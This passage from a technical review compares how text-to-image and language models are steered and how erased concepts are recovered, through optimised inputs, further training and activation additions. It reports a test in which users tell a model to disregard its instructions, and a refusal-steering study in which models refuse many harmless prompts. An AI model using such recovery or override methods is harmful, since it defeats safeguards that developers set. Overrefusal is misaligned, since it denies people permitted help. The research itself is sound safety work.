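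Even when the bound is low, particular inputs can bring the target back far more often, because the probability $p$ is an average over a chosen set of embeddings. Mansi and colleagues compared bounds and recovery searches in 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept. In four of them, at least one search succeeded at a rate above the certified bound. The prompts responsible were mostly incoherent, and the researchers suggest that the direction they chose had missed these prompts.

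This does not contradict the theorem, but the certificate does not limit what a determined search can achieve. The samples for each concept also came from 600 prompts, so the guarantee extends to other prompts only as far as those 600 represent them. The guarantee does not cover partial images, added noise or further training.

### Hosted services and published weights

Which recovery tests are relevant depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts an image generator decides what its users can change, but anyone who downloads a model can change all of it.

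| What the recovery test changes | Possible on a hosted service | Possible with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding | Only if the service accepts custom embeddings | Yes |
| Starting or partial image | Only if the service accepts images or latents | Yes |
| Noise during generation | Only if the service offers that setting | Yes |
| Activations | No | Yes |
| Weights, through further training | Only if the service offers training | Yes |

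Users of a hosted service cannot switch off a negative prompt, an embedding projection or an activation edit that runs on the company's machines, but anyone running a model from published weights can leave that step out. Lu and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to editing weights, and Chatthee and colleagues exclude detachable modules from their comparison for the same reason. An edited text encoder is also easy to replace if the original is public.

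A hosted service can therefore combine an edited model with run-time protection. Weng and colleagues tested one such defence, called IRECE. At a chosen denoising step, it uses cross-attention to mark the positions in the latent associated with the target and replaces them with fresh noise:

$$z_t^* = (1-M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi$$

$M$ is 1 at marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is random noise. The edited model then completes the image, usually with something else in the target's place.

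In the hardest test, with inverted images and access to the edited weights, IRECE reduced the recovery rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 per cent for RECELER and from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE. In the main version described in the paper, IRECE takes the attention maps from the unedited model, perhaps because an edited one responds less to the target's name. A company using this version would have to keep both models on its servers.

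### Further training

Copies of a published model keep its weight edits, but anyone with a copy can train it further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief training restores ten objects erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One form of training reversed ESD's objective, and the other used pictures of the erased object.

| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After training with the reversed objective | After training on pictures |
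|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The paper's text gives 59.03 per cent for UCE with the reversed objective, but the ten results in its table average 48.8 per cent. In a timing test on one object, both kinds of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were dormant rather than gone. That is plausible, but training on pictures also teaches the model something new. For art styles erased with ESD, such training raised average similarity to the painter's style to 0.666, well above the original model's 0.219. Training on pictures of golf balls instead lowered the share of images in which the classifier recognised them, from 68.5 per cent after UCE's edit to 15.0 per cent. Measuring how much knowledge had survived would require comparing the edited models with one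 that had never learned the concept.

Erased concepts can also return when the model is trained on pictures that don't show them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They separately erased three kinds of object and trained on others. The table shows how often detectors found the erased concepts before and after this ordinary training. EraseDiff is another method that retrains the model.

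| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

These results reverse the usual ranking. UCE was among the easiest methods to get around with optimised inputs, but its erasures hardly changed under harmless training, while ESD's almost vanished. (UCE's stability on unsafe content means less, because its edit had still left such content in 64.9 per cent of images.)

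Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model to explain why erased concepts return. In this model, part of the concept comes back whenever new training moves the weights in directions that overlap with those the erasure suppressed. Training on other faces may pull ESD's weights back towards their original values, which already suited faces in general. UCE redirects particular names, and training on pictures of other people with their own names should do little to undo that. This would explain the difference between the two methods, but the experiments did not test it.

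UCE's stability does not hold when the model is trained on the erased concept itself. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, six models edited to erase Van Gogh's style were briefly trained further on pictures in that style. Afterwards, between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent of images from ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune lacked the style. The share fell only from 92 to 72.5 per cent for AdvUnlearn, but from 99 per cent to zero for CeFlune, the paper's own method. The paper presents CeFlune's reversibility as potentially useful if the reason for erasing a concept no longer applies.

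Ordinary training can also make an erased concept appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars and other objects from a model, trained it on unrelated objects, then asked for an airplane and got a car. They found this problem with ESD, UCE, MACE and one other method, but not with SalUn or EraseDiff.

### Adding the concept back to the activations

Shi and colleagues tested whether an edited model's denoiser still responds to the target concept, without changing the model's weights or prompt. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded less to the target after erasure, and added a fixed combination of these features to the edited model's activations. As a control, they did the same with random features.

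The experiment covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 67 of the 78 combinations, the erasure had worked well enough to test recovery. The erased concept returned in 40 of those 67 under at least one of two ways of choosing the layers. It returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The detectors sometimes counted fragments of a concept as the concept itself, such as cat fur without a cat.

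Recovery in this test does not prove that the edited model had kept the concept, because the added direction came from the original model. That direction could produce the target even when the prompt did not mention it, so it may have supplied some of the missing content. Shi and colleagues do not establish how much information about the target remains after erasure.

They also call the main results exploratory because they made some design choices after seeing test images. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the chosen features and none of 48 with random ones. In the main experiment, the best rate for cats erased with UCE was 76 per cent. In a small test on FLUX, with a dog breed erased by double projections, the counts were 11 of 48 for the chosen features and 8 of 48 for random ones.

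## How the comparison comes out in language models

Researchers steer language models in the same two ways as image models, and they have compared the two more directly. On the conditioning side, they reword the prompt or alter its input embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts the prompt's tokens before its first layer. On the internal side, they fine-tune the weights or add a steering vector $w$ to the activation $h$ at each token:

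$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The simplest choice of $w$ is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that do not. This is the same arithmetic used on embeddings, applied to activations inside the network.

Steering through the prompt and steering through the internals are harder to separate in a language model than in Stable Diffusion, because a language model has no separate text encoder. The same layers process the prompt and generate the answer, and each new token draws on the prompt through attention in every layer. An instruction in the prompt therefore changes activations throughout the answer.

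### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison covered 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Most of the other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept.

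A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it responded to the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on five requests and measured the score on five others.

The table averages the scores over the two layers of each model.

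| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through trained edits | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | Weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |

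Prompting's lead comes entirely from the larger model, which followed instructions much better than the smaller one.

The simple steering vectors steered poorly even though they could identify the concepts. In a separate test of recognising a concept in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, difference in means scored 0.942 and the direction learned by a linear classifier scored 0.940. When the researchers used the classifier's direction for steering, its steering score was only 0.098. A direction that recognises a concept well can therefore steer poorly. The same caution applies to Moon and colleagues' finding that activations identify a visual concept in new wording better than text embeddings do, so their erasure results are the stronger evidence.

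Part of the problem may be where the activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the steering operation fixed and varied the source of the vector in three instruction-tuned models. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. Vectors from text that merely contained the behaviour were weaker, and the difference-in-means method in *AxBench* averages over whole texts of that kind.

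### Better steering methods

Later work narrowed the gap between steering vectors and prompting, and in some tests closed it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a training objective under which adding the vector is meant to make an answer with the concept more likely than an ordinary one, and removing its direction is meant to do the opposite. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, a RePS vector scored 0.892 and prompting scored 1.075. On the newer 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547.

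Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders because automatic labels described many features poorly. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, the results for several sites came close to LoRA's AxBench score but stayed below prompting. The features introduced their concepts almost as well as prompts did, so most of the remaining gap with prompting probably comes from less relevant or less fluent answers. The selection also favoured features likely to steer well, so the results describe the best features rather than typical ones.

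Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, overtook prompting on AxBench by imitating it. They ran the same answers through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally everywhere. Their method makes the strength depend on the activation itself:

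$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\ u\cdot h + b)$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $z$, $u$ and $b$ are learned during training. If $u\cdot h + b$ is 0.9 at one token and −0.2 at the next, the method steers at the first token but not at the second.

The method is trained in every layer to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes. It scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 on the larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. A version with constant strength, trained the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053. Most of the improvement over older vectors therefore comes from imitating the prompt across all layers, and varying the strength adds less. On the smaller model, the method also made answers noticeably less relevant to the request.

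Results were mixed for instructions about the format of an answer. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting produced the right format in 85.7 per cent of cases and the best internal method in 71.9 per cent. The internal methods came closer to prompting on Phi-3 Mini and beat it on two other models, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. A single fixed vector cannot express the number in an instruction such as a request for two sections. Combining a prompt with steering worked better than prompting alone on all four models, and reached 93.1 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, but it made some models' answers less coherent.

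### Broad aims and exact wording

How well steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 concepts in three areas (personality, sentiment and features of language), each with three levels of detail. The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-9B. Each score is again a harmonic mean of three ratings, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompts contained no worked examples.

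| Level | Example | Prompting | RePS vector | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | High enthusiasm | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| Manner | Celebratory emphasis | 3.21 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Exact wording | The word "hooray" | 3.12 | 1.92 | 0.09 |

(These are averages of the paper's detailed results. Its prose gives somewhat lower figures for the steering methods.)

Steering matched prompting when the aim was broad, but did much worse when the answer had to contain particular words. The pattern was similar on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the RePS vector scored only about 1.0 on exact wording. On those two models, prompting with three worked examples did better than steering even for broad aims.

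### Keeping a concept out

Most of these tests add a concept, whereas erasure removes one. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to erasure. They gave the model requests that encouraged it to write about a concept and tried to keep that concept out of the response. On Gemma-2-9B, instructing the model to avoid the concept scored 1.447 out of 2, and steering away from it with the RePS vector at layer 20 scored 1.100. On the largest Gemma-3 model, the scores were 1.258 and 1.031.

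The order reversed when users told the model to disregard its instructions. In this test of 20 simple rules, prompting's score fell to 0.275 on the largest model, while steering scored 0.734. Larger models resisted these requests less, probably because they also follow the user's instructions more readily. Steering's score depended heavily on the layer. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the 0.561 for prompting.

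### Steering refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered a model's internals to make it refuse dangerous requests more often, and measured what else changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They recorded which features were active while the model refused one dangerous request, then tested which of those features increased refusals across a wider sample. During generation, they held the best feature at a fixed high value.

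The table compares this with a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety before answering. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
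| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts but also two thirds of the safe ones, and its MMLU accuracy was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers found no refusals among its benchmark answers, so the low score came from wrong answers. Amplifying a feature for philosophy also reduced accuracy, and in some tests reduced it further, which suggests that amplifying a feature can do this damage even when the feature is unrelated to refusal. The effect was milder on Llama-3.1-8B, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent and GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent.

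The system prompt barely reduced accuracy, but it led the model to refuse many harmless questions. On a second set of safe prompts, which use alarming words such as "kill" in questions about software, the model refused 55.2 per cent with the system prompt and 45.6 per cent with the stronger feature setting.

The loss of accuracy resembles the artefacts that strong sparse-autoencoder steering causes in image models. One possible reason, based on Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements, is that holding a feature at a constant value also steers the model at tokens that a prompt would hardly affect. O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only when a classifier flags a prompt, so that most harmless requests would not be steered.

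### Unlearning through the input

Some methods try to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten something, without changing its weights. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk et al., 2023) did this for text classification by putting labelled examples in the prompt, with the label reversed for the example to forget. If a model had learned that a film review was positive, the prompt would label it negative. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this makes the model give wrong answers rather than forget, and that a classification test reveals little about what the model knows.

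*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu et al., 2024) instead changes the input embeddings. Its method, ECO, detects prompts about the target and adds noise to their token embeddings. SAFREE also replaces the embeddings of suspect tokens, but it removes a chosen direction rather than adding noise. In a few examples, Llama-3-70B could still answer the corrupted prompts but could not repeat them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) described ECO as the state of the art among methods that guard a model without retraining it.

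Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, compared ECO with twenty published methods that edit weights. They tested agents, in which a language model works in steps and can call tools such as a database. They trained personal details of 5,000 invented people into the weights of three models, then tried to remove the details of 1,000. A detail counts as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, summary or answer. The score is

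$$K = (1-L)\,(1-|\Delta R|)\,(1-\Delta D)$$

where $L$ is the leak rate for the people to be forgotten, $\Delta R$ is the change in that rate for everyone else, and $\Delta D$ is the increase in the share of runs in which the agent breaks down. With a leak rate of 5 per cent and 2 per cent for each of the other two, the score would be 0.91.

ECO scored 0.91 on Mistral-7B and 0.92 on Qwen3.5-9B. It was the only method that stopped the targeted leaks while leaving other people's details and the agent intact. The top-ranked method varied by model, however. None of the twenty weight-based methods demonstrably removed the details. Most left them easy to elicit, disabled the agent, or failed to match a model retrained without the details.

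ECO does not remove the details either, since it leaves the weights unchanged. The test used a fixed set of questions that named each person. A question that described someone without naming them might not trigger the detector, much as erased objects can return when an image prompt describes them without naming them.

Input methods have a further advantage in agents, because private details may be in the prompt or a database, where editing the weights cannot remove them. Yu and colleagues stored such details only outside the weights. Tests of the weights found nothing, but the Llama agent leaked the details in 22 per cent of queries when they were in the prompt, 60 per cent when in searchable text and 86 per cent when in a database.

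### Why instructions work better in language models

Prompting does well in these comparisons partly because developers train language models to respond to prompts, which Jørgensen and Hansen note makes it hard to match. That training includes requests to avoid things, whereas the captions used to train image models mostly name what a picture contains. This difference fits the results, since the Gemma models largely kept a concept out when told to, while the image models went on drawing Van Gogh after an instruction to forget him.

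FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image still often drew what a prompt had excluded, so a better text encoder does not remove the difference. A possible explanation is that these models use a separate network to make the picture, while in a language model the network that processes the negation also writes the answer and was rewarded in training for following requests to exclude things. Training a denoiser on many prompts that exclude things, with the encoder held fixed, would test this explanation directly.
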